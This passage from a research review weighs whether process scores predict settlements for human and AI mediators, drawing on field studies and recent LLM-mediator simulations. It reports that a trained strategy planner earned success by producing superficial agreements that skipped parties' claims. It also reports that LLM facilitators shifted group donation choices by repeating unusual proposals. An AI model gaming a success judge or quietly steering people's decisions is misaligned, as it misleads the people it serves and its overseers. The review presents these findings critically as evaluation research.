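Conduct should predict joint gains better when there are more gains to find, and Kong and colleagues found this for trust. They scored each negotiation by the share of its issues that the parties could trade against one another. The correlation between trust and joint gains was 0.09 when no issues could be traded and 0.39 when all of them could. An evaluator who guessed that the more trusting of two pairs had the higher joint gains would be right about 53% of the time in the first case and 63% in the second. Trust also correlated more strongly with integrative behaviour when there was more to trade (0.51, compared with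 0.25). Disclosure seems likely to follow the same pattern, though the researchers did not test that directly.

These figures don't apply to the measure of integrative potential used in KODIS. The jersey buyer and seller can trade at least the refund and her review, two of the four issues, so the dispute would score 0.5 or more on Kong and colleagues' scale. On the KODIS scale, which compares the two lists of weights, it scored about 0.08. Someone who mistook 0.08 for a score on Kong and colleagues' scale would wrongly conclude that nothing in the conversation was worth scoring.

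It also matters when trust is measured. In a preliminary analysis of the laboratory studies, Kong and colleagues found that trust had a correlation of 0.11 with joint gains when it was measured or manipulated before the negotiation, and 0.28 when it was measured at about the same time as the behaviour or the result. Trust can change as people talk, so the later measure may be more accurate. But a negotiation that is going well also makes people more trusting, and that can't affect a measure taken beforehand. A transcript has the same weakness as the later measure, because everything in it happened while the deal was taking shape.

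## Do mediators' methods predict settlements that last?

Laboratory studies of negotiation usually end once the researchers have added up the points, but a real settlement has to hold after the mediation ends. The jersey seller may promise a full refund and never send it, or send it and then post another nasty review, and a score taken on the day of the agreement would not capture either outcome.

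A few researchers have watched human mediators handle real disputes and then followed up with the parties months later. These studies are mostly small, but they give some reason to doubt that the settlements that look best when they are reached are the ones that last.

### Good terms did not last longer

Pruitt and colleagues (1993), in *Long-Term Success in Mediation*, recorded 73 community mediation sessions in Buffalo, New York, each lasting about 75 minutes. They coded what the mediators and disputants did, interviewed the disputants right afterwards, and phoned them four to eight months later. Long-term success meant that people had kept to the terms, were getting on reasonably well and had no new problems.

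The researchers found no correlation between short-term and long-term success. They measured short-term success by whether the disputants reached an agreement, achieved their goals and felt satisfied. Clear and workable terms did not predict long-term success either. The better predictors were joint problem-solving, in which the disputants worked on the problem together during the session, and procedural justice.

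This is some of the best evidence for scoring the conversation, but 73 disputes are not many. A study of that size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.2 more often than not, so good terms may still help a little. Joint problem-solving also depends on the disputants. Two neighbours who can work through their complaints in front of a mediator can probably do so on their own six months later, whoever the mediator was.

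A related article, *Disputant and Mediator Behaviors Affecting Short-Term Success in Mediation* (Zubek, Pruitt and colleagues, 1992), examines mediators' conduct in 73 hearings at two centres in New York State, probably many of the same ones. Short-term success was more likely when mediators showed empathy, structured the discussion and got people thinking. But short-term success did not predict long-term success in the Buffalo cases, so an evaluator can't assume that these methods made the settlements last.

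### What observers saw in Maryland's courts

*What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (Maryland Administrative Office of the Courts, 2016) looks more directly at how mediators' methods relate to later results. People who came to court for a trial, often over a small claim or a tenancy, could first try mediation or a settlement conference. Observers sat in on 116 of these sessions and coded what the mediators and parties said. About half the cases ended in an agreement.

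The researchers questioned the participants before and after the session, and again by telephone an average of 4.3 months later. After 12 months, they checked court records to see whether anyone had returned to court to have the result enforced. They statistically grouped the mediators' moves into three strategies and separately measured the share of the session spent in caucuses (private meetings with one side).

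| What the mediator did more of | What went with it at the time | What went with it months later |
|---|---|---|
| Eliciting: asking the parties for solutions, summarising them and checking whether they would work | More agreements; more mutual understanding; less sense of pressure from the mediator | More people who had changed their approach to conflict; fewer returns to court |
| Reflecting: naming the parties' feelings and underlying interests | More people who said the other side had taken responsibility and apologised; more confidence in talking to the other side | Nothing significant |
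| Offering: giving opinions and promoting the mediator's own solutions | Nothing significant | Less satisfaction with the result; fewer people who had changed their approach to conflict |
| Caucuses | More sense of pressure; less satisfaction; no significant link with agreement | Less consideration for the other side; more returns to court |

An evaluator's scores for reflecting and offering opinions would depend on when they were measured. On the day of the mediation, reflecting looked useful and offering opinions looked harmless. A few months later, reflecting had no detectable benefit and offering opinions was associated with worse results. An AI that copied the court mediation Welsh and Shestowsky describe, which relies heavily on caucuses and opinions, might therefore do more harm than its settlement rate suggested.

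Eliciting has the best record of the four, but part of its link with agreement is circular. The largest component of the eliciting score is how often the mediator summarised solutions. Under the observers' codebook, this includes summarising an agreement the parties have made or handing them a written copy. Reaching an agreement therefore raises the mediator's eliciting score. Eliciting's link with fewer returns to court is more convincing because the researchers controlled for whether the parties had agreed.

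That analysis is still fragile. It used 21 explanatory variables on only 97 cases. Each extra tenth of the session spent in caucus was associated with roughly 80% higher odds of returning to court, but the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 14% to 180%. The researchers also tested the four strategies against 18 outcomes, which makes 72 tests. Chance alone would produce three or four significant results, and they found 15, so some of the links are probably real, but the data don't show which ones. Observers recorded whether mediators reflected a feeling, but not whether they had identified the feeling correctly.

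As in Buffalo, agreement was associated with many good feelings at the time but had no significant link with anything the researchers measured later. Settlement probably does keep some people out of court, though, even if it doesn't leave them thinking better of each other. In the study, the estimated odds of returning to court after a full agreement were about a fifth of the odds after no agreement, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A partly overlapping team, Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter, compared Maryland small claims litigants who used these processes with others who went to trial, and found that cases settled this way were less likely to return for enforcement within a year.

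Maryland researchers also studied mediation between parents in custody disputes. According to the Maryland Judiciary's summary, eliciting was again associated with more agreements, while a directive style was associated with more adversarial court motions over the next 12 months. The results for caucuses differed, however. Parents who spent more time in caucus were more likely to feel that the mediator respected them and stayed neutral, according to the Resolution Systems Institute, which summarises research on court mediation, perhaps because some parents can't bear to sit across from a former partner and are relieved to have a private room.

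### Forty-seven studies and no dependable technique

The two Maryland studies disagree about caucuses, and a wider review found many more disagreements of this kind. *Report of the Task Force on Research on Mediator Techniques* (Wissler, 2017), written for the American Bar Association, reviewed 47 studies and sorted mediators' actions into seven categories, including pressing the parties, offering opinions, eliciting solutions and holding caucuses. No category had consistent effects on any of the three sets of outcomes: settlement and related results, the disputants' perceptions and relationships, and their lawyers' perceptions. For most combinations of action and outcome, at least half the studies found no effect.

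Eliciting solutions did best here too. It generally made settlement more likely, and no study reported that it did harm. Pressing the parties mostly made settlement more likely or made no difference, but some studies linked it with fewer settlements and worse relationships. Caucuses during mediation made settlement more likely in disputes between unions and employers but made no difference in other disputes.

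When mediators used private meetings before the mediation to build trust, settlement rose and later conflict fell. The meetings had no effect or did harm when mediators used them to get people to accept proposals. Bergen and Kraus told their pre-mediation AI not to suggest outcomes, which seems sensible given these results.

Technique may still matter despite the inconsistent record. Researchers used the same label for different methods and compared those methods with different alternatives. In two overlapping studies of civil cases, mediators who pressed hard settled fewer cases than those who gave a balanced evaluation, but more than those who stayed neutral. Whether pressing helps settle a case therefore depends on what the mediator would otherwise have done. Wissler also counted every study equally, regardless of rigor, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

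Still, this research gives evaluators no basis for assigning points to an AI mediator's actions, such as ten for a caucus and five for a summary. Wissler and Weiner (2017), in *How Do Mediator Actions Affect Mediation Outcomes?*, warn mediators against claiming that "the research" shows any action to be best practice. There is even less evidence on lasting results, which only a few of the 47 studies examined. The mediators in all the studies met the parties in person, so it isn't clear how much the findings apply to mediation by chat.

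### How a helpful mediator can look harmful

In the custody study, a directive style included enforcing rules of behaviour. Mediators mostly have to do that when parents are shouting at each other, and those parents are probably more likely to file hostile motions afterwards. The motions could easily have resulted from the parents' conflict rather than the mediator's style. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a third factor, here the difficulty of the case, affects both the supposed cause and the result.

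This can be badly misleading. Suppose a mediator handles 100 easy disputes and 100 hard ones, and holds private meetings mainly in the hard ones. A settlement counts as a success if it is still in force a year later.

| | With private meetings | Without private meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Easy disputes | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) |
| Hard disputes | 32 of 80 succeed (40%) | 6 of 20 succeed (30%) |
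| All disputes | 50 of 100 succeed (50%) | 70 of 100 succeed (70%) |

The meetings raise the success rate by 10 percentage points in both easy and hard disputes. But an evaluator who looks only at the bottom row will conclude that they lower it by 20 points, and will mark the mediator down for holding useful meetings.

An evaluator can correct for this by comparing easy disputes with easy ones and hard disputes with hard ones, if she can tell them apart. Suppose she judges difficulty from the case file and gets one dispute in five wrong, at the same rate with and without private meetings. Among the disputes she labels easy, about 65% succeed with private meetings and 77% without. Among those she labels hard, the figures are about 43% and 55%. Although the meetings help and she has controlled for difficulty as she judged it, they still appear to lower the success rate by 12 points in both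 groups.

Something like this may have happened in the New York hearings. Settlement was less likely when mediators put more pressure on the disputants, even after Zubek and colleagues controlled for earlier escalation, hostility at the start and whether the issues were intangible. Wissler reports the researchers' explanation that stubborn disputants led mediators to press harder and also settled less often. The controls covered the dispute as it stood at the start of the hearing, but not how stubborn the disputants were during it.

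The Maryland researchers could adjust for more, including whether anyone had called the police and how the parties talked during the session. But a good mediator may have improved how the parties talked. If reflecting someone's feelings stops her insulting the other side, and the analysis treats the lack of insults as a sign of an easy case, it will underestimate the mediator's effect.

Confounding can also make a method look better than it is. Asking people for solutions is much easier when they have some to offer, so eliciting solutions may partly be a sign that the parties were ready to settle. The bias generally favours mediators who do little, because easy cases need little intervention. It would apply just as much to an AI mediator that steps in only when the messages turn angry.

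### Studies that assigned people at random

Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning cases at random, since hard cases then fall about evenly into both groups. They have sometimes done this to test mediation as a whole. Department of Justice Canada's *The Effectiveness of Using Mediation in Selected Civil Law Disputes* is a meta-analysis comparing mediation with alternatives such as litigation, arbitration and negotiation, but only some of its studies used random assignment. In the table, a positive effect favours mediation.

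| Outcome | Average effect | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 0.11 | 20 |
| Perceived fairness | 0.14 | 10 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 0.10 | 15 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 0.13 | 11 |
| Perceived compliance | 0.16 | 5 |
| Long-term satisfaction | 0.15 | 1 |

All of these effects are small by the usual standards. The settlement effect remains in the ten studies with random assignment, where it averages 0.12. The evidence on compliance is much weaker. Only one of the five compliance studies used random assignment, and they measured whether people thought the terms had been kept, which may differ from whether the money was paid.

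The meta-analysis can't show which style of mediation produces lasting agreements. Of its five compliance studies, two covered facilitative mediation, one covered a mixed style and none covered purely evaluative mediation. The other two didn't record the style.

*Child custody mediation and litigation* (2001) followed families for much longer, until 12 years after researchers had randomly assigned them to mediate or litigate. Parents who lived apart from their children had stayed more involved with them if they had mediated, and this had not led to more conflict between the parents. They had also changed their agreements more often, 1.4 times on average compared with 0.3, according to the Resolution Systems Institute. An evaluator who counted every changed agreement as a failure would have scored mediation below litigation. But parents who adjust the schedule as their child grows up are arguably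 doing better than parents who keep one written for a toddler. The sample was small, with roughly 50 parents in each group, and the comparison doesn't show what the mediators did to produce these results.

### How long should an evaluator wait?

None of these studies compares waiting periods, so they don't show exactly how many months to wait. A reasonable minimum is to wait until both sides' promises are due. In the jersey dispute that might be a few weeks, since all that remains is for the seller to send the money and each side to take down a review. The two sides have no future dealings to protect, so there is little reason to wait much longer.

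When people have to go on dealing with each other, as neighbours, separated parents, and landlords and tenants do, it seems sensible to wait six months to a year before checking whether their settlement has lasted. A few weeks would be too short. The Buffalo researchers waited four to eight months, and the apparent harm from mediators' opinions in Maryland showed up after about the same time.

The wait before follow-up should also be the same for every mediator in a comparison. The Maryland telephone interviews took place two to eleven months after the session, and people reached later were less likely to report having changed their approach to conflict. If an evaluator interviewed one AI's users sooner after their sessions than another's, she might find a difference caused only by the timing.

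Waiting also has drawbacks. The Maryland researchers reached only 42% of participants by telephone, and those who felt that the mediator had listened were more likely to be reached. This would make mediators in general look better than they are. Records avoid this problem because nobody has to answer the phone. The researchers could look up court files a year later, and an online marketplace could check whether a refund had gone through and whether the reviews were still up. But records can also mislead, since someone who never returns to court may have given up on getting her money.

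Compliance may also be too common to separate good mediators from mediocre ones. *Mediation of Interpersonal Disputes*, an evaluation of programmes in North Carolina, found that people mostly complied with both mediated and informal agreements. When most people comply, an evaluator would learn more by asking how the two sides are getting on.

Newer models could replace an AI mediator within the year it takes to see whether its settlements last. A court choosing a system now has to rely on early scores because it can't wait for next year's enforcement records. It can still collect the later results and check which early scores predicted them.

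## Do process scores predict results for AI mediators?

Researchers have begun to run a shorter version of that check on AI mediators. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded both how a mediator behaved and where the dispute stood when the conversation ended. None followed the parties afterwards, so they can't show whether a settlement lasted. In two of the four, language models also played the disputants. That makes it practical to simulate thousands of disputes, but people might respond differently to the same mediator.

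### Highly rated messages

*ProMediate* is a simulation based on six cases from the teaching materials of Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation. In one case, a drug company and a health-care organisation negotiate a contract for a new antidepressant. In another, four states, a ministry and a river authority argue over water during a drought. Claude Sonnet 4 plays every party, using a ranked list of that party's preferences on each topic. Another language model mediates and must decide when to speak and what to write.

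An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, tracks each speaker's position through the conversation and scores agreement between each pair of parties from 0 to 1. The score averages five factors, including acceptance of the proposed terms, shared goals and a cooperative tone. Consensus is therefore a less strict measure than settlement, because two parties who write warmly but accept nothing could still score fairly well.

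The researchers calculate five measures.

| Measure | How they calculate it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus change | Average consensus over the last ten turns, minus the average over the first ten | The result |
| Topic-level efficiency | Change in agreement on a topic, divided by the number of turns that mention it | The result, relative to the amount of talk |
| Response latency | Delay between a fall in consensus of more than 0.1 and the mediator's next message | The mediator's conduct |
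| Mediator effectiveness | Trend in consensus over the five turns after a message, minus the trend over the five turns before | The parties' immediate response |
| Mediator intelligence | GPT-4.1's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well a message deals with misunderstandings, emotions, poor reasoning and breakdowns in communication | The mediator's conduct |

Of these, mediator intelligence is closest to what most people would call a process score. Effectiveness measures how much a mediator's message changes the trend in the parties' consensus. If consensus on the price was falling by 0.02 a turn before the message and was rising by 0.01 a turn afterwards, the message scores 0.03.

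Across individual messages, the rank correlation between the intelligence rating and effectiveness was 0.01 (p = 0.89, meaning chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong 89% of the time). Parties were no more likely to move towards agreement after a message the judge rated highly than after one it rated mediocre.

A comparison of three mediators on a single case seems to support the same conclusion. The paper defines latency in turns but reports it in seconds.

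| Mediator | Intelligence rating | Response latency | Consensus change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.84 | 4.26 s | 8.99 points |
| o4-mini | 3.87 | 5.47 s | 9.34 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.79 | 2.36 s | 4.71 points |

OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest consensus change, though its rating was almost a full point below GPT-4.1's and it was the slowest to respond. Its lead over GPT-4.1 in consensus change was only 0.35 points on one case, which is too little to rank them. GPT-4.1 also rated its own messages, so its ratings may be biased toward its own writing style. The comparison is evidence against using speed as a measure of quality, since the fastest mediator produced about half the consensus change of the other two.

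### What a correlation of 0.01 leaves out

The correlation of 0.01 covers only the five turns after each message, but an evaluator cares more about where the parties end up. The main experiment in *ProMediate* provides some evidence on that by comparing two versions of GPT-4.1 as mediator. The generic version had simple instructions, while the "socially intelligent" one had instructions to diagnose what was going wrong and choose among several styles of mediation. Each figure below is an average over 30 conversations.

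| How the parties behave | Rating (generic / social) | Effectiveness (generic / social) | Consensus change (generic / social) | Consensus change with no mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 4.46 / 4.32 | 1.18 / 0.82 | 20.13 / 22.59 | 18.74 |
| Avoiding | 4.26 / 4.45 | 0.17 / 0.89 | 14.31 / 13.25 | 17.49 |
| No assigned style | 4.29 / 4.21 | 2.01 / 0.25 | 10.93 / 11.39 | 11.36 |
| Competing | 4.23 / 4.32 | 1.75 / 0.59 | 7.01 / 10.65 | 6.83 |

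The mediator with the better rating had the smaller consensus change with three of the four kinds of party. More surprisingly, the mediator with the higher effectiveness score had the smaller change with all four. Movement right after a message evidently didn't predict movement over the whole conversation well, so a rating that fails to predict immediate movement might still predict overall movement.

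There is a hint that the intelligence rating weakly predicts consensus change. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of measures that rise and fall together. The rating did not fit clearly into either group, but the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.2 between it and consensus change. That is about as strong as the link Kong and colleagues found between people's integrative behaviour and joint gains.

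After reading some of the conversations, the researchers suggested two reasons why ratings did not predict results. One is resistance, meaning that competitive parties reject even excellent suggestions. If resistance were the main reason, ratings should predict results best among accommodating parties and worst among competing ones. In the table, the better-rated mediator did worse than the other with accommodating parties and better with competing ones. This doesn't support the explanation, though the test is rough because the two mediators' ratings never differed by more than 0.19 of a point.

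The other explanation is "constructive friction". A good mediator may expose a hidden disagreement, so that consensus falls before it rises. This is plausible and would be familiar to human mediators. If it is right, highly rated messages should raise consensus by the end of the conversation, even if they don't within five turns. The correlation of about 0.2 fits that prediction, but three of the four comparisons between mediators don't. The researchers could have tested it directly by comparing each conversation's average rating with its final consensus, but they did not report such a test. They also suggest that the friction helps people reach long-term agreement, which a simulation that ends with the conversation can't show.

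Two measurement problems may be enough to explain why the scores predict effectiveness poorly. GPT-4.1 gave most messages a 4 or a 5, and a scale that barely separates good messages from bad ones can't predict much. Effectiveness is also a noisy measure, because mediators tend to step in when consensus has just dropped, and consensus may then recover whatever they write.

The last column of the table shows that avoiding parties did better with no mediator than with either version of GPT-4.1, and that parties with no assigned style did about as well without a mediator as with one. This is a more basic problem, because a score for mediation can't be expected to predict results well when mediation makes so little difference to them.

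### Prompt mediators and effective ones

*SoCRATES* tests more mediators on harder disputes and measures the result better. A model searched the web for real public disputes in eight fields, and GPT-5.4 rewrote them with fictional names. One scenario is based on the planned closure of a Manhattan hospital. The operator and the regulator have to settle what happens to emergency care, neighbouring hospitals and the staff, and whether the operator should apologise for cutting services early.

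DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties. The researchers kept a scenario only if three trial runs without a mediator all ended in an impasse. They collected 40 such scenarios and ran each under 15 conditions. One was a basic version, and the other 14 each changed one thing, such as the parties' tempers, their cultural background or the length of the dispute's history. Eight mediators each handled all 600 combinations, for a total of 4,800 runs. Unlike the mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment, they could not see what the parties privately wanted.

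As in *ProMediate*, an LLM judge tracks consensus on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rescores a topic only at turns where the parties actually discuss it. The researchers calculate three measures from these scores:

timeliness = (1 − d / 10) × 100

effectiveness = (S_after − S_before) / (1 − S_before) × 100

consensus gain = (S_mediated − S_unmediated) / (1 − S_unmediated) × 100

Here, d is the number of turns between a drop in consensus of at least 0.1 and the mediator's next message. If the mediator stays silent for ten turns, timeliness is zero. S_before is the consensus just before a message, and S_after is the consensus five turns later. S_mediated and S_unmediated are the final scores for the same dispute with and without the mediator. If the parties reach 0.40 on their own and 0.58 with a mediator, the mediator closes 0.18 of the remaining 0.60 gap, for a consensus gain of 30.

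| Mediator | Consensus gain | Timeliness | Effectiveness | Share of turns after which it spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 79.9 | 24.6 | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 80.9 | 24.6 | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 75.8 | 23.1 | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 76.4 | 24.6 | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21.0 | 79.0 | 18.1 | 16.4% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 20.4 | 72.0 | 19.2 | 14.6% |
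| Solar Pro 3 | 19.9 | 84.6 | 16.7 | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7 | 84.6 | 19.7 | 31.1% |

The two most timely mediators, Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B, had the two lowest gains, so an evaluator who chose the most timely one would have chosen badly. Across all eight mediators, the rank correlation between timeliness and gain is about −0.28.

This doesn't show that promptness is harmful. Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B also talked far more than the others, and a mediator that talks constantly will usually respond to trouble quickly. A mediator that spoke at random, without reading the dispute, would score roughly 79 for timeliness if it spoke after 32% of turns and about 68 if it spoke after 23%. Among the other six mediators, the correlation between timeliness and gain is about +0.71. Six is a very small sample, but the pattern suggests that promptness is a decent sign only in a mediator that chooses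 when to speak. An evaluator who scores timeliness should at least record how often the mediator speaks.

The best time to intervene also depended on the dispute. With competing or hot-tempered parties, messages helped most early in the conversation. When there was a third party or a long history to keep track of, later messages helped more, perhaps because by then there was something to summarise. An evaluator could not tell from timeliness which kinds of dispute the mediators could handle, because average timeliness hardly varied between the eight fields (from 77.8 to 81.1), while average gain ranged from 16.6 in disputes within organisations to 41.3 in buying and selling.

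### A score that contains part of the result

Effectiveness correlated with consensus gain much better than timeliness did. Its rank correlation across the eight mediators is about 0.76. When the researchers ran the basic version of every scenario three times, the median scores gave a correlation of 0.98 for effectiveness and −0.14 for timeliness.

However, part of the link with effectiveness is built in, because both measures come from the same consensus scores for the same conversations. If a conversation ends with high consensus, consensus must have risen at some point, and some of that rise will fall within five turns of a message. The formula also credits the mediator with progress that the parties would have made anyway. If consensus is already rising by 0.01 a turn and goes from 0.40 just before a message to 0.46 five turns after it, the message scores 10 even if it is only a greeting.

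Qwen3-30B's results in buying-and-selling disputes show how badly process scores can mislead. Its messages averaged 19.1 for effectiveness, but its consensus gain was −7.9, so the parties ended up further apart than they did without a mediator. Consensus may have risen after its messages and slipped back between them, or it may have risen even more in the runs without a mediator. Only the comparison with the unmediated run revealed the problem. When scores were averaged over all eight mediators, legal disputes ranked second of the eight fields on effectiveness but seventh on gain.

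Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProMediConv*, built a measure with similar strengths and weaknesses. They simulated disputes based on 972 cases from Chinese books on mediation. An LLM judge rated each party on a four-level scale of readiness to resolve the dispute, and the researchers averaged the change from start to finish. This average correlated at 0.68 with the success rate and at 0.74 with success as judged by eight experienced human mediators.

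This is the best result so far for any score taken from the conversation, but the significance levels suggest that it comes from only about a dozen data points. It also seems to hold better between cases than between mediators. Wei and colleagues tested five general-purpose models with four kinds of prompt each, and across those 20 set-ups the correlation between the parties' change of attitude and the success rate is only about 0.1. Adding the team's own trained mediator and two specialised legal models, which mostly did poorly on both measures, raises it to about 0.5. The set-up with the largest change of attitude succeeded in 77% of cases, while another with a smaller change succeeded in 86%. All of these models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, were small or old by 2026.

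Like effectiveness in *SoCRATES*, the measure describes what happened to the parties, not what the mediator did. Most people who have come round are about to agree. The measure could be quite useful for noticing during a long mediation that things are going well, but it doesn't show which of the mediator's messages to copy.

Wei and colleagues have more direct evidence that a mediator's choice of strategy can change the result, at least with simulated parties. They used the same small model to write every message but varied the method of choosing among 11 strategies, such as appealing to the law or asking one party to take the other's perspective. The mediator succeeded in 68% of cases when strategies were chosen at random and in 91% when a trained planner chose them. However, the planner had learned from an LLM's judgement of success in the same kind of simulation, and the researchers noticed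 mediators ending disputes with superficial agreements that skipped some of the parties' claims. Some of the extra successes may be agreements like these.

### What observers preferred

The other two studies used people, and both used the jersey dispute. Hale and colleagues published a pair of experiments in March 2026. In the first, GPT-4 read 1,782 finished disputes between people, message by message, and rated from 1 to 10 how badly each needed a mediator. Its average rating was 5.51 for disputes that ended in an impasse and 3.16 for those that settled. If both sets of ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen failed dispute would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen settled one about 84% of the time. The average covers the whole conversation, including any final message in which someone says they are leaving, so it isn't purely a forecast. Still, the disputants' words clearly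 carried a lot of information about the result.

The researchers then compared GPT-4's interventions with those of untrained people. They took 20 disputes in which both GPT-4 and a person had chosen to step in, and showed each of 106 observers one dispute up to that point, followed by the two messages. Without knowing which message came from the model, the observers preferred GPT-4's by 71 to 35. They also rated it higher for timing, for the reason it gave and for making a resolution more likely (7.39 out of 10, against 6.33). Hale, Kim and colleagues had first reported this preference a year earlier, in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* (2025).

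Observers favored GPT-4's messages two to one, but nobody in those disputes received them. The observers were predicting that the messages would help, and the experiment could not test that prediction. *Robots in the Middle* had the same limitation.

### Human mediators who acted like the model

For their other experiment, the researchers collected 98 live disputes with a human buyer, seller and mediator. The mediators were untrained and seemed to have little effect. Disputes settled 81% of the time when the mediator stepped in at least once and 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The mediators thought more highly of their own performance than the disputants did.

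The researchers then removed the mediators' messages from the transcripts and asked GPT-4o where it would have stepped in. They measured how far the human's pattern differed from the model's as follows:

D = Σ_i | h_i − m_i |

where h_i is the number of times the human had intervened by message *i*, and m_i is the number of times the model would have. If the human stepped in after the third message and the model would have done so after the fifth, the counts differ by one at two points, so D is 2. A smaller distance means that the two behaved more alike.

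In the half of the disputes where the human mediator's timing was closer to the model's, 11% ended in an impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The difference, roughly nine disputes, was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Human mediators whose reasons for stepping in, such as a misunderstanding or an unreasonable demand, more often matched the model's had significantly fewer impasses (p = 0.013). Disputants also had higher subjective value when the mediator's timing was closer to the model's, though this explained at most 12% of the variation.

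The researchers did not assign anyone to behave like GPT-4o, so the link between matching its decisions and getting better results could come from confounding. It does not establish that GPT-4o chooses good moments to intervene, or that people do better by choosing the same ones. Suppose a buyer and seller are polite from the start. Neither the human mediator nor the model steps in, so D is zero, a perfect match, and the dispute settles as it would have anyway. Now suppose another pair trade insults for 12 messages. The human steps in after the third message, while the model would have done so after the fourth and the ninth. D is 5, although the human's decision was sensible, and the dispute is likely to fail whoever mediates. Long disputes also give the two patterns more chances to differ, and the formula does not adjust for length.

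The match between GPT-4o and the human mediator could also be a result of successful mediation rather than its cause. GPT-4o read conversations in which the disputants had already responded to the human. If the human had calmed them down, neither the human nor the model would have had a reason to step in later, so the two would match.

Comparing reasons avoids some of this, because that measure leaves out disputes in which the mediator stayed silent. But some disputes have an obvious, fixable problem, such as a simple misunderstanding, that a person and a model would both spot. Those disputes would show matching reasons and a high settlement rate even if the mediator's message made no difference. The researchers write that a model has to mediate directly between people before anyone can say how well it does the job.

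### An AI mediator in live disputes

Hale and Gratch came closer to that in September 2026. They assigned people playing the seller to GPT-5, an untrained human mediator or no mediator, which avoids most of the confounding.

| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 59 | 50 |
| Messages from the mediator per dispute | 7.1 | none | 6.2 |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | none | 7% |
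| Disputes ending in an impasse | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |

GPT-5 made far more trade-off suggestions without writing many more messages. Sellers also became calmer after it intervened. GPT-4.1 rated the negative emotion in their messages at 0.24 just before an intervention and 0.18 just after, on a scale from 0 to 1. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after human mediators intervened.

Furious people often calm down whether or not a mediator steps in. To account for this, Hale and Gratch had the smaller model that timed GPT-5's messages also mark where it would have stepped in during the disputes with no mediator. Sellers' negative emotion did not fall significantly at those points, so GPT-5's messages probably did calm sellers.

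The impasse rates followed the order that the process scores would predict, but they did not differ significantly (p = 0.53). The data are consistent with GPT-5 doing anything from lowering the impasse rate by 25 percentage points to raising it by 11, compared with having no mediator. An experimenter would need about 340 disputes in each group to have a good chance of confirming a difference as large as the one between the AI and human mediators, and more than 800 for the smaller difference between GPT-5 and no mediator. Any effect of calming people and suggesting trade-offs was too small or uncertain to detect among the study's 164 disputes, so the study doesn't show that these techniques fail to produce settlements.

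There is somewhat better evidence on the value of the agreements. Trade-off suggestions should matter most when integrative potential is high. Joint gains did rise more steeply with integrative potential under GPT-5 than under the human mediators, but the difference was marginal (p = 0.056). It was significant for the seller's own points (p = 0.04) but not for the buyer's (p = 0.16). One result just under the usual 0.05 threshold, out of three such tests, isn't very strong evidence.

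The points also combine how often disputes ended in agreement with how good the agreements were, because an impasse counts as zero. About half of the disputes ended in impasse, so the AI group could have scored more at high integrative potential because it reached better agreements or because it reached more of them. Either would be welcome, but only better agreements would mean that the suggested trades were good.

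Hale and Gratch say the trade-off suggestions may explain the joint gains, but that confirming this needs further study. They did not test whether disputes with more suggestions ended in better deals. Even a clear difference in that test would not isolate the effect of the suggestions, because GPT-5's messages also differed from the human ones in many other ways, including more active listening and more questions.

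Two features of the design limit how far the findings apply. The buyer in every dispute was GPT-4o, which Hale and Gratch used because many human buyers don't get angry enough to need a mediator. Every agreement therefore required the consent of a language model, which may respond differently from a person to another model's suggestions. In the printed dispute that collapsed over apologies, GPT-4o walked away. The human mediators were untrained online workers, and their disputes failed slightly more often than those with no mediator. Doing better than them is a low bar, and the study can't show how GPT-5 compares with a professional.

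### Scoring the mediator or the parties

The four studies disagree less than they seem to, because some scores describe the mediator's behaviour and others describe the parties'. There is little evidence that scores of the mediator's behaviour predict results. An LLM judge's rating of the mediator's messages was almost unrelated to the parties' next moves, promptness was a bad way to pick a mediator, and observers' preference for GPT-4 has not been tested against results. The scores that did go with results mostly describe the parties, such as their movement towards consensus after a message in *SoCRATES* or the growing trouble that GPT-4 detected in the jersey disputes. These scores predict results better largely because they are early measures of the result itself, which is also why they can't show that the mediator caused it.

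Trade-off suggestions are the most promising exception. The mediator makes them, there is a clear reason they should help, and the group that received more of them did at least as well on every outcome measure. But the evidence that they led to better agreements is still marginal.

Two larger experiments with people, on group decisions instead of disputes, give some reason for caution about assuming that process scores predict results. Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, put 1,475 people into 281 groups to choose a city for a sporting event. Each person knew things that the others didn't, so a group had to pool its information to find the best city. With GPT-4o guiding the discussion, groups shared more information, which a process score would reward, but they did not choose significantly better. Human guides made no significant difference to the choice either.

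Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people divide real donations among charities in groups of three. Help from a small, fast model (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini) did not significantly increase agreement, though most groups already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having the help. Many praised it for including everyone, but it did not make turns more evenly shared. The models also changed where the money went, lowering one charity's share by up to 5.5 percentage points, apparently by repeating the more unusual proposals until they sounded reasonable. An evaluator who looked only at participants' approval and the agreement score would have missed this change.

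Neither experiment involved people angry with each other, and a mediator may have more to fix in a dispute. But in both, as in Hale and Gratch's, the AI improved something that a process score would measure without clearly improving the main result. An evaluator who has only the transcripts can reasonably use them to rule out a mediator that talks constantly or never suggests a trade. Transcripts are not yet a sound basis for claiming that one AI mediator will settle more disputes than another.

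## Do warmth and disclosure pay when an AI negotiates for one side?

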